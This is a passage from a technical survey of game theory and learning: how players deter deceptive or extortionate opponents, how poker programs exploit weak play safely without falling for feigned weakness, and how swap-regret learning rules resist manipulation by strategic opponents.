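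Alon and colleagues accurately describe the high-threshold sender's refusal to play as deterrence, because the sender knows that the receiver is committed to hurting them both. But the threat deterred it from trading at all and didn't make it honest. The low-threshold sender kept deceiving but earned less from it, so the mechanism only limited its deception.

Neither sender had a good reason to become honest. If a sender with a threshold of 0.5 bargains openly, a DoM(0) receiver with no minimum of its own can push it to an even split, which leaves the sender no profit. Deception may be its only way to profit. A receiver content with 0.3 would leave this sender a profit of 0.2 a round, giving it something to lose.

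A receiver that meets many senders might still gain from punishing at a loss, if later senders hear about it and make better offers. The simulations can't show this, because each covers a single game between two players.

### Milder responses

Grim trigger punishes an accidental slip as harshly as a deliberate one. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this, since SoftMax players sometimes make poor moves by chance. The 2024 version also mentions, but doesn't simulate, tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A receiver in the ultimatum game could do something similar by refusing for a few rounds after a greedy offer and then accepting again.

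Replacing $T - t$ in the earlier condition with the number of refused rounds shows how long such a punishment must last. For a sender with a threshold of 0.1, two refused rounds are enough if the receiver always notices a greedy offer, but five are needed if it notices only one in four. Refusing for the rest of the game is therefore often harsher than necessary. But the ℵ-mechanism never readmits a type it has excluded, so a forgiving receiver would need different tests as well as a different policy.

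Alon and colleagues suggest that a warning would be enough if the players could talk, though their agents can't. But a deceiver might not believe a warning if the receiver gives up nothing to send it. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* argues that because animals have an incentive to exaggerate their willingness to carry out a threat, signals of a coming threat are credible only if the signaller gives up something to send them. A single refusal would meet this condition in the ultimatum game. A receiver who turns down an offer of 0.1 loses 0.1, while a sender with a threshold of 0.1 loses eight times as much.

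A victim could also leave the game. In the ultimatum game this is the same as refusing everything, because the receiver has nobody else to play with. A victim with another partner waiting would lose little by leaving, so its threat to leave would be credible. But the same option can also strengthen an exploiter. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes players who could replace their partners. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, while their partners averaged 16.1. Players who had the power but did not extort averaged 22.1 cents.

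The last alternative is to build a deeper model of the opponent. This risks an arms race, and Alon and colleagues warn that a deceiver who knows how the victim learns can manipulate the learning too. Learning also takes time, during which the deceiver keeps profiting, and twelve rounds may not be enough. Even a DoM(2) receiver, which understands the DoM(1) sender from the start, has to let the sender keep at least 0.6 of each endowment.

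### Irritation in the trust game

The idea of answering exploitation with total non-cooperation comes from research on people. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) studies a ten-round game between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of the tripled amount as they like.

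If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each ends the round with 30. If the investor sends nothing, the investor keeps 20 and the trustee gets nothing. Withdrawing therefore costs the investor 10 and the trustee 30. A trustee who keeps all 60 units once gains an extra 30, but loses 30 in every later round in which the investor sends nothing.

Hula and colleagues modelled withdrawal as irritation. A player mixes two ways of playing:

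$$\pi = (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{calm}} + w\,\pi_{\text{irritated}}$$

The weight $w$ starts at 0 and can rise to 1. It goes up by a fixed step when the partner does worse than expected and down by the same step when the partner does better. The irritated player doesn't plan ahead, feels no guilt about earning more than the partner, and ignores everything it has learned about the partner. This response resembles an out-of-belief policy, except that it sets in gradually and the partner can reverse it.

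In one simulation with a step of 0.5, the researchers made the trustee return too little in round 2. The investor's irritation rose to 0.5, and it retaliated in round 3. The trustee had allowed for irritable investors, and the retaliation raised its estimated probability of facing one to 58%. It returned more than expected in round 4 and saved the partnership. In a second simulation with the same opening, the trustee didn't consider irritation and missed the chance to make amends. The investor's irritation rose to 1, investments stayed low, and both players earned far less than they could have.

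The second trustee was punished without being able to foresee it. The same may be true of many exploiters outside the laboratory, since being better at predicting choices doesn't guarantee a good model of someone's anger.

Hula and colleagues fitted their model, which adds irritation and risk aversion to their earlier one, to 93 pairs of real players. One investor stopped investing after each of two poor returns. The new model reproduced these drops to zero in 43% and 53% of simulated runs, compared with 11% and 13.5% for the earlier model. The new model predicted 43% of investors' choices, compared with 20% by chance. But it is very flexible for such short games. In an earlier version of the paper, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017) concede that it uses seven parameters to explain ten choices per person.

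Fifty-five of the trustees had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, which often involves sudden breakdowns of trust. Using the model, Hula and colleagues classified 60% of these trustees, and 29% of the others, as either feeling no guilt or not considering that investors might become irritated. After sorting the pairs by this feature, they found no remaining difference in average play between those with and without the diagnosis. Deterrence seems to fail with some partners because they don't anticipate the punishment, and with others because they intend to exploit the investor regardless.

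### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Experiments on extortion show more directly what people will pay to resist exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that in the repeated game one player can force the two scores into a fixed relation:

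$$\tilde\pi - P = s\,(\pi - P)$$

Here $\pi$ is the extortioner's average score, $\tilde\pi$ is the partner's, $P$ is the payoff when both defect, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the extortioner chooses. If $s$ is 1/3, the extortioner's score exceeds $P$ by three times as much as the partner's does. The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's even more. If it cares only about its own score and simply adapts, its best response is to cooperate every time.

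According to Press and Dyson, only a partner with a theory of mind can do better against an extortioner. It can treat the situation as an ultimatum game and withhold cooperation until the extortioner settles for less. This works only if the extortioner is still responding to the partner's moves. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) discusses an extortioner that "goes to lunch", Press and Dyson's phrase for fixing a strategy and no longer responding. The partner can then only give in or reduce both scores.

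In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), sixty students each played 60 rounds of the game against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. The most extortionate program cooperated 69% of the time after both players had cooperated, and 54% of the time after it had defected against a cooperating partner. Otherwise it always defected. Other programs were generous and let their partners outscore them.

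The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones, although both kinds gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate. The extortionate programs outscored their partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Cutting cooperation by ten percentage points cost the most extortionate program €0.029 per round, about 2.6 times the €0.011 it cost the student.

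The programs couldn't change their strategy, so the experiment shows that people punish extortion but not that punishment deters it. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) raises the possibility that the students were also slow to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated, yet students learned to cooperate with them.

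Later evidence suggests that whether people punish extortion depends on the circumstances. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants knew they were playing a computer and had more time to learn. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortioners scored higher than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may see little point in punishing a machine that won't respond, though the longer game could also explain the difference.

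Human extortioners can respond to punishment, but they don't always back down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes games in which players could win a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Their partners often defected in protest, at a cost to themselves. The extortioners didn't become more cooperative, and in one version of the game most of them became less so. Without the bonus they would have earned less than generous players, but the bonus made extortion profitable. A victim who knows only the payoffs inside the game can therefore underestimate how severe a punishment has to be to work.

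*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it can be part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In other games, cooperation broke down because of attempts at extortion.

### Why carry out a costly threat?

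Suppose the alarm has sounded and the sender offers 0.1 again. A receiver that refuses gives up 0.1 and can't undo the earlier rounds. If no later offer depends on the answer, a receiver that wants the highest reward will accept. A sender that can simulate this receiver will know that and ignore its threat to refuse, which economists call a non-credible threat.

The ℵ-policy avoids this problem because the receiver doesn't reconsider. It is programmed to refuse once every type has failed, and the DoM(1) sender knows this. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work to define this kind of commitment as a signal that a player sends before play, which gives that player more reason to follow through and leads the other player to expect it. In one of Schelling's examples, someone tears off their steering wheel. More often, people keep their commitments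 because breaking them would lose them their reputation and, with it, future agreements.

By this definition, a program that nobody can see is not a commitment. The simulation gives the sender an exact copy of the receiver's rules, but a real deceiver would have to inspect the rules or infer them from how the victim had treated others.

A threat can deter a deceiver even if the deceiver is unsure that the victim will carry it out. For example, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 might face an alarm that sounds as soon as it makes a greedy offer. Imitating a random sender faithfully is worth 0.4 a round, or 4.8 over twelve rounds. If the sender instead offers 0.1 from the start, it gets 0.8 in the first round, then another 8.8 if the receiver doesn't carry out the threat and nothing more if the receiver does. Deception is therefore the worse choice if the sender thinks the receiver is more than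 about 55% likely to carry out the threat.

People sometimes give in to threats that are not credible in theory. *Uncertainty Modulates the Effect of Transcranial Stimulation* cites bargaining experiments in which several participants did so, and mentions fear as one explanation. Anger may help the people making threats by leading them to carry out threats they would drop on calm reflection. In the 2017 version of their paper, Hula and colleagues say that the irritated policy would be hard to justify by the player's own payoff, but that the possibility of a breakdown encourages partners to behave well.

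Committing to punishment also has risks. The 2024 version of Alon and colleagues' paper points out that a deeper opponent can manipulate a punishing policy too. For example, an opponent that wanted the receiver to earn nothing could deliberately set off the alarm that triggers punishment. An opponent can also gain by staying ignorant of a threat. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* gives the example of dominant founding females in *Polistes* wasp colonies, which rarely leave the nest and so may be insensitive to some of their subordinates' threats. And if an extortioner has already fixed its strategy when it meets a victim committed to grim trigger, neither can give way, and both lose for the rest of the game.

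## Exploiting weak play without being trapped by feigned weakness

In a zero-sum game, a player can protect itself with minimax play, but it then earns little from an opponent that plays badly. Adapting to the opponent's mistakes can earn much more, but it also lets a strong opponent set a trap by making mistakes on purpose and then punishing the player for adapting to them.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can feign weakness without losing anything on average. Ganzfried notes that the game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a player who does this averages zero against anyone, even someone who always plays Rock. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) suggests that it seems desirable to play Paper more often if an opponent has played Rock in each of the first thousand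 rounds.

*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) describes a poker program that plays an approximate equilibrium for a fixed number of hands while it observes its opponent. It then plays the best response to what it has seen, and keeps updating its observations. Against weak programs in two-player Texas hold'em, it won significantly more than the equilibrium strategy did.

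A rock-paper-scissors player using the same method would switch to Paper after the opponent had played Rock a thousand times. If the opponent then switched to Scissors, the player would lose the next 500 rounds, because Paper stays the best reply to the observed frequencies until Scissors has appeared half as often as Rock. The opponent would have lost nothing on average by playing Rock, since Rock averages zero against the equilibrium strategy. In the hidden-matrix game, by contrast, opening with the misleading row left the deceiver 4 worse off in the first round.

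Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, say that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive adversaries. Newer agents that learn to exploit don't necessarily avoid the problem. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a neural network that reads the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand from a set of weak opponents, twice as much as a similar agent without that record. It also held its own against equilibrium players. But Murgoci and colleagues assume that flawed opponents never adapt, and neither result shows how the agent would do against someone who plays badly for a while and then stops.

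### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The value of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself. A strategy is safe if it guarantees this value in expectation against every opponent. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) loosens this to ε-safe strategies, which fall short of the value by at most ε. A strategy's largest possible shortfall is its exploitability, or exposure. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing Paper has an exposure of 1, because an opponent who always plays Scissors wins 1 a round from it.

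McCracken and Bowling let ε vary with the results so far and added a small allowance each round, which shrank over time. Their proof of safety holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved their conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

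Their solution is to keep a running balance of what the opponent has given away. The player starts with a balance of zero and plays an equilibrium strategy. After each round, it works out what its strategy would earn on average against the move the opponent actually made, and updates the balance:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v$$

Here $k_t$ is the balance before round $t$, $\sigma_t$ is the player's strategy, $a_t$ is the opponent's move, $u$ is the player's average payoff and $v$ is the value of the game. In the next round, the player may use any strategy whose exposure is no larger than the balance, and picks one that does well against its model of the opponent. In one version of the method, the player waits until the balance covers a full best response, while in another it risks whatever is available immediately.

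Because the exposure never exceeds the balance, the balance can't fall below zero. The balance equals the player's expected earnings so far minus the value of the rounds played, so those earnings never fall below that value. The player should use the average payoff instead of actual winnings to avoid treating a lucky win as a gift and risking money the opponent could have kept by playing the same way with different luck.

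The player doesn't have to judge whether a mistake was genuine, because the opponent loses the same amount whether the mistake is deliberate or accidental. A deceiver can therefore win back at most what it gave up.

Safe exploitation requires what Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift, meaning that the opponent's strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player's. Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because Rock, Paper and Scissors all average zero against the equilibrium strategy. Even an opponent who always plays Rock, and is easy to beat, gives none. The balance therefore stays at zero, and the player can't safely deviate from the equilibrium strategy.

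To see the method work, give the opponent a fourth move, Fumble, which loses 1 against everything. A competent opponent never uses it, so the value is still zero and the player's equilibrium strategy is unchanged. Now suppose the opponent plays Rock nine times, fumbles once, and later springs a trap:

| Rounds | Opponent's move | Player's strategy | Average payoff per round | Balance afterwards |
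|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Rock | a third each | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Fumble | a third each | +1 | 1 |
| 11–12 | Rock | Paper | +1 | 3 |
| 13–15 | Scissors | Paper | −1 | 0 |
| 16 onwards | any | a third each | 0 or more | 0 or more |

The opponent uses the trap to win back everything it had lost, and then the player returns to equilibrium. Adapting leaves the player worse off, since it would have finished 1 ahead by playing the equilibrium strategy throughout. If the opponent had really been weak and kept playing Rock, the player would have won 1 in every later round.

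With a smaller balance, the player can shift its strategy part of the way. If the balance is 0.3 and the player expects Rock, it could play the equilibrium strategy 70% of the time and Paper 30% of the time, for an average gain of 0.3 a round against Rock. It does better by starting from the equilibrium strategy and moving 30 percentage points from Scissors to Paper, so that it plays Rock about 33%, Paper 63% and Scissors 3% of the time. This gains an average of 0.6 a round against Rock, and the most the player can lose on average is still 0.3 a round.

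The accounting is harder in poker because a hand shows only part of the opponent's strategy. The version Jeary and Turrini describe assumes the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that didn't come up, so it counts only the mistakes the player has seen and underestimates what a weak opponent is giving away.

### Restricted Nash responses

A running balance limits how much a player can risk, but the player still has to find the strategy that wins the most within that limit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, began by measuring how badly a best response to one opponent does against others. They computed a response to each of seven poker programs and played it against all the others. They counted winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

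A strategy designed to exploit a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it, while an approximate equilibrium strategy won only 93. But the exploiting strategy lost 620 against the equilibrium strategy. An opponent that could imitate A60 for long enough and then switch to equilibrium play would therefore reduce the player almost to the level of someone who always folds. Even when two programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, the strategy designed to exploit the first won 30% less from the second than a strategy designed for the second did.

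Johanson and colleagues proposed restricted Nash responses as a compromise. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays the best counter to the player's strategy. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, describe this as a game that starts with a chance move, seen only by the opponent, which decides whether the player faces the fixed model or a rational opponent. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this enlarged game is the restricted Nash response. The rational opponent knows that the player is trying to exploit the model, so it generally won't play its usual equilibrium strategy.

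In plain rock-paper-scissors, if the model is an opponent who always plays Rock, the responses work out as follows:

| Probability p of the model | Player's response | Gain per round against Rock | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | a third each | 0 | 0 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, Paper 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| above 2/3 | Paper | 1 | 1 |

At $p$ = 0.5, for instance, the rational opponent plays Scissors two thirds of the time and Paper one third. Against this mixture of opponents, the player does equally well with Rock and Paper, and worse with Scissors. The player's response gets two thirds of the maximum gain with one third of the maximum exposure. Tossing a weighted coin between the equilibrium strategy and Paper could also gain 0.67 against Rock, but with an exposure of 0.67.

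In larger games, $p$ gives finer control. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little gain often greatly reduced exposure. They also proved that when $p$ is above zero, a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any other strategy with the same or less exposure.

By itself, this limits the loss per round but not the total. A deceiver who baited the player with Rock could switch to Scissors and win 0.33 per round until the player changed its response. Tying the permitted exposure to Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance would limit the total loss too, since the player would have to return to equilibrium once it had used up the opponent's gifts.

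### When the starting strategy is only approximate

These guarantees assume that the player knows an exact equilibrium strategy to return to, but in full-scale poker it usually doesn't. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs solve a simplified version that treats similar hands and bet sizes as the same. The solution is only an approximate equilibrium (an ε-equilibrium) when the program translates it back to the real game, and a clever enough opponent can beat it.

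Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with a lower baseline, the worst average payoff that the player's starting strategy could yield. An exploitation method is "prime-safe" if it guarantees at least that payoff. The player keeps a balance as before, but measures gifts and exposure from the new baseline.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with a strategy of 40% Rock, 30% Paper and 30% Scissors. Its worst opponent always plays Paper and wins 0.1 a round on average. An opponent who always plays Rock wins nothing on average, so each round the player loses 0.1 less than it would against the worst opponent. After nine rounds, these differences add up to enough for the player to risk playing Paper once. If the opponent answers with Scissors, the player is down 1 on average after ten rounds, which is the most its starting strategy could have lost on average.

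Prime-safety therefore allows exploitation even in plain rock-paper-scissors, but only because it counts an opponent's failure to punish flaws in the player's strategy as a gift. A poor starting strategy gives the player more freedom but a weaker guarantee. Ge and colleagues similarly argue that traditional safety is too strict when computational limits make the starting strategy exploitable anyway.

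### Mixed interests and more than two players

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium strategy can do very badly against an opponent who doesn't play their part of the equilibrium. Minimax play is designed for opponents who will hurt the player even at their own expense. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) defines a compromise, the ε-safe equilibrium, in which the player best-responds to an opponent who minimises the player's payoff with probability ε and otherwise maximises their own.

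In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. If both swerve, both get 0. If one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1, and if both go straight, each gets −10. Going straight is worthwhile only if the other driver swerves at least 90% of the time. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver therefore swerves with probability 0.9, while the minimax strategy is always to swerve. If ε is above 0.1, a malicious opponent goes straight too often to justify the risk, and the ε-safe strategy switches from the equilibrium strategy to always swerving.

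Sometimes the best compromise is a strategy other than Nash or minimax. In Ganzfried's example of a guard choosing which of three targets to defend, the Nash strategy is best until ε reaches 0.314, a third strategy is best from there to 0.569, and the minimax strategy is best after that. The example's payoffs give the guard a worst-case average of about −3.06 with the Nash strategy, −1.77 with the third strategy and −0.96 with minimax.

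In games with more players, one player best-responds while each of the others is malicious with its own probability. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, but that finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. A player with models of its opponents can use those models in place of the malicious behaviour, which gives a form of restricted Nash response for these games.

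This gives less protection against feigned weakness than a running balance does, because the player has to choose ε in advance and the definition doesn't track what an opponent has given away over repeated play. Ganzfried also uses "irrational" broadly, to include an opponent pursuing payoffs that the player has misjudged.

### Certifying each exploit before using it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that measures how exposed each new strategy would leave it before playing that strategy. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and groups similar situations together, such as those in which the opponent holds a weak hand and faces a bet. It tracks how often the opponent takes each action and computes a confidence interval for each frequency, accounting for its repeated checks during the match. The agent treats a habit as exploitable only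 when the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.

The agent then builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest deviation the interval allows, and computes restricted responses at several values of $p$. For each response, it searches the entire game tree for the opponent's best counter. If the agent's expected loss against that counter exceeds a set limit, it rejects the response and tries a lower $p$. This check doesn't use the model, so a false model can reduce the agent's gains but can't push its expected loss over the limit.

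Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em. Matches lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. Averaged over the opponents, the gains above equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match were:

| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Largest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
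| Certified responses | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Waiting for test exploits to win money, then best-responding | 0.034 | not certified |

The certified method earned about six times as much as the one that waited. It earned almost as much as the coin toss, with a small fraction of the coin toss's exposure. Its advantage over a fixed $p$ of 0.5 was slight. But in a smaller comparison, a fixed $p$ of 0.7 exceeded the 0.15 limit by 65%, and someone using a fixed value would have to make the same check to know this.

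In one test of this trap, the opponent displayed a strong bad habit, waited for the agent to adapt, and then played the best counter. The certified agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, or about 7 over the match, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.25 per hand, or about 1,000. In tests against this and two other adaptive opponents in three games, the agent stayed within its certified limits in all 36,000 hands.

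The budget applies to each hand, so the guarantee alone would permit a loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance would permit no expected loss. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) instead gives the agent a fixed total budget for departing from its starting policy. Each departure uses up some of the budget, and the agent never refills it. When the budget runs out, or the opponent seems to have changed, the agent returns to the starting policy. This limits how much adaptation a deceiver can exploit, but the budget will also run out against a truly weak opponent.

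Li and Huang's agent earned about 18% of what it could have earned with full knowledge, mainly because it had too little evidence. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time rather than 10% requires about a thousand observations, and 800 hands provide only tens for each group of situations. Of 12 opponents with small, widespread errors, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing from three opponents with glaring errors worth at least 1.30 chips per hand, because the situations where they erred came up too rarely. The method also needs a game small enough to search completely.

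Watching an opponent for longer doesn't always help, because in poker a fold ends the hand without revealing the cards. Guo (2026) points out in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that records of revealed hands never include the ones an opponent folded, however many hands the player collects. Two opponents can fold equally often but require different responses, because one folds weak hands and the other folds strong ones.

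The player can learn more by staying in hands it would normally fold, to make the opponent show its cards. But this costs money, and a deceiver could exploit it. Guo therefore requires these probing strategies to keep the same worst-case guarantee as the exploiting ones. Over a million hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, probing raised the gain that the player could be sure of from 0.485 to 0.692. The estimates assume that the opponent's strategy never changes, so a deceiver who changes style can still lead the player to the wrong exploit. The worst-case guarantee holds even against opponents who adapt.

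## Learning rules that a strategic opponent cannot manipulate

A running balance protects a player only in zero-sum games, where the player can measure every gain and risk against the value of the game. When the players' interests partly agree, a player has no such baseline and often doesn't know what its opponent wants. It can instead follow a fixed learning rule that gradually shifts play towards actions that have done well, as many programs that bid in online auctions or set prices do. The rule needs no model of the opponent, so the opponent can't exploit a false model, but the opponent may be able to exploit the rule.

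Researchers call the player that follows the rule the learner and its opponent the optimizer. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. The optimizer knows the rule and both players' payoffs, and plans its moves for the whole game to earn as much as possible. The optimizer is in the same position as the DoM(1) sender, but it manipulates the learner rather than deceiving it, because the learner has no beliefs about its opponent.

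### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, minus what it actually earned. Swap regret allows more alternatives. The learner may replace each of its actions with another wherever it played it, choosing the replacement separately for each action. If the learner played $b_t$ in round $t$, the optimizer played $a_t$, and $u$ is the learner's payoff, then

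$$R = \max_{b}\sum_t \big[u(b,a_t) - u(b_t,a_t)\big], \qquad R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{f}\sum_t \big[u(f(b_t),a_t) - u(b_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $f$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. Both measures treat the optimizer's moves as fixed.

Six rounds of rock-paper-scissors show the difference:

| Rounds | Learner | Opponent | Learner's winnings | Best replacement | Winnings with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
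| 1–2 | Rock | Paper, Scissors | −1 + 1 = 0 | Scissors | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 3–4 | Paper | Scissors, Rock | −1 + 1 = 0 | Rock | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 5–6 | Scissors | Rock, Paper | −1 + 1 = 0 | Paper | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The opponent used each move twice, so playing any single move in all six rounds would have earned 0. The learner also earned 0, so it has no regret. But it has a swap regret of 3, because the opponent's moves varied with the learner's and the learner didn't take advantage of this.

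A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains a common one called exponential weights or multiplicative weights. It gives each action a weight that grows with what the action would have earned so far, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. In one version, the weight doubles each time the action would have earned 1. No-regret rules have to randomise, because an opponent that could predict every move could make the learner lose every round.

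### Changing play midway

The benchmark for an optimizer is its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a fixed strategy, which may be a random mix of actions, when the learner best-responds. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found a game in which an optimizer can earn much more than this from a no-regret learner. Each cell of the table gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

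| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

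The optimizer does better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. As a simplified illustration, suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far, starting with Left:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | What Left, Middle and Right would have earned by the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
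| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

In the last 450 rounds, Middle is the learner's best response. The learner doesn't play it because Middle's total still includes the 500 the learner would have lost by playing it during the first half. The optimizer averages 0.9 a round, and this approaches 1 as the small payoff of 0.1 shrinks. The learner earns 0 overall, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so it has no regret. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have gained that much by playing Middle every time it played Right.

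Practical rules shift their play more gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every "mean-based" rule, one that rarely plays an action whose total has fallen well behind the best. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based. The optimizer can predict the learner's play from the running totals without knowing exactly which mean-based rule the learner uses.

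In this game, the manipulated learner earns 0, the same as in the Stackelberg outcome. In an auction, manipulation can leave the learner worse off than the Stackelberg outcome would. Hartline describes an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller facing a buyer who uses a mean-based rule can take all the gains from the trade.

### Why low swap regret prevents manipulation

Blum and Mansour's method avoids swap regret by running a separate ordinary no-regret rule for each action. The rule for action X learns mostly from rounds in which the learner was likely to play X, and recommends whether to keep playing X or switch. The learner then mixes its actions so that the probability of consulting an action's rule equals the probability of playing that action. For example, suppose the rule for X recommends X 80% of the time and Y 20%, while the rule for Y recommends X 40% and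 Y 60%. The learner plays X with probability 2/3, because consulting X's rule 2/3 of the time and Y's rule 1/3 of the time leads it to play X with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

This method defeats the plan in Deng and colleagues' game. As Hartline explains, when the learner moves from Left to Right, it starts collecting fresh evidence about Right. The optimizer is now playing Bottom, so this evidence immediately favours Middle, and the learner switches to it. In the simplified version, the optimizer would then lose 2 in nearly every one of the last 450 rounds instead of winning 2.

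Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer facing a learner with no swap regret can't average more than its Stackelberg value $V$ in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\alpha^b$ be the mix of actions the optimizer used in the rounds where the learner played $b$. Then $b$ must be a best response to $\alpha^b$, since otherwise the learner would have earned more by replacing $b$ with another action in those rounds. The optimizer could therefore have committed to $\alpha^b$ and received $b$ in response. No commitment can earn more than $V$, so the optimizer's average payoff in those rounds is at most $V$. This holds for every $b$, so its overall average is also at most $V$.

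Hartline's version of the proof also covers a learner with a little swap regret. If $\rho_b$ is the average amount per round that the learner could have gained by replacing $b$, and $r$ is its average swap regret over all rounds, then

$$\sum_b \beta_b\,u_O(\alpha^b,b) \;\le\; \sum_b \beta_b\,(V + C\rho_b) \;=\; V + Cr$$

where $u_O$ is the optimizer's payoff and $C$ is a constant that depends on the game. The argument fails for ordinary regret because that lumps all the rounds together. In the example, Right is a best response to the optimizer's overall mix of half Top and half Bottom, but not to what the optimizer was doing while the learner played Right.

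The learner needs to know only its own payoffs to get this protection. It doesn't have to identify the optimizer's type, estimate how deeply it reasons or notice any manipulation. An optimizer can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating one fixed strategy, provided the learner has no action that another strategy always matches or beats. Once the optimizer has found that strategy, deeper reasoning about a learner with this protection gains it almost nothing more over a long game.

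Low ordinary regret is sometimes enough to prevent manipulation. Deng and colleagues show that the same cap holds for any no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a zero-sum game. However, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that, in general, a learner must have low swap regret to rule out manipulation.

### A cap that may be too high

The Stackelberg value can be a bad outcome for the learner. In the ultimatum game, regret is calculated as if the sender's offers were fixed, so rejecting any offer above zero counts as a mistake. A receiver with no regret must eventually accept nearly all such offers, and a sender that offers 0.1 every round will keep 0.9. The sender doesn't need to pose as a random sender to get this. Refusals that would have won the receiver an even split from a threshold sender count only as losses, because neither kind of regret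 includes the better offers that refusing would bring. The next section describes some rules that lead the receiver to hold out for a fair share.

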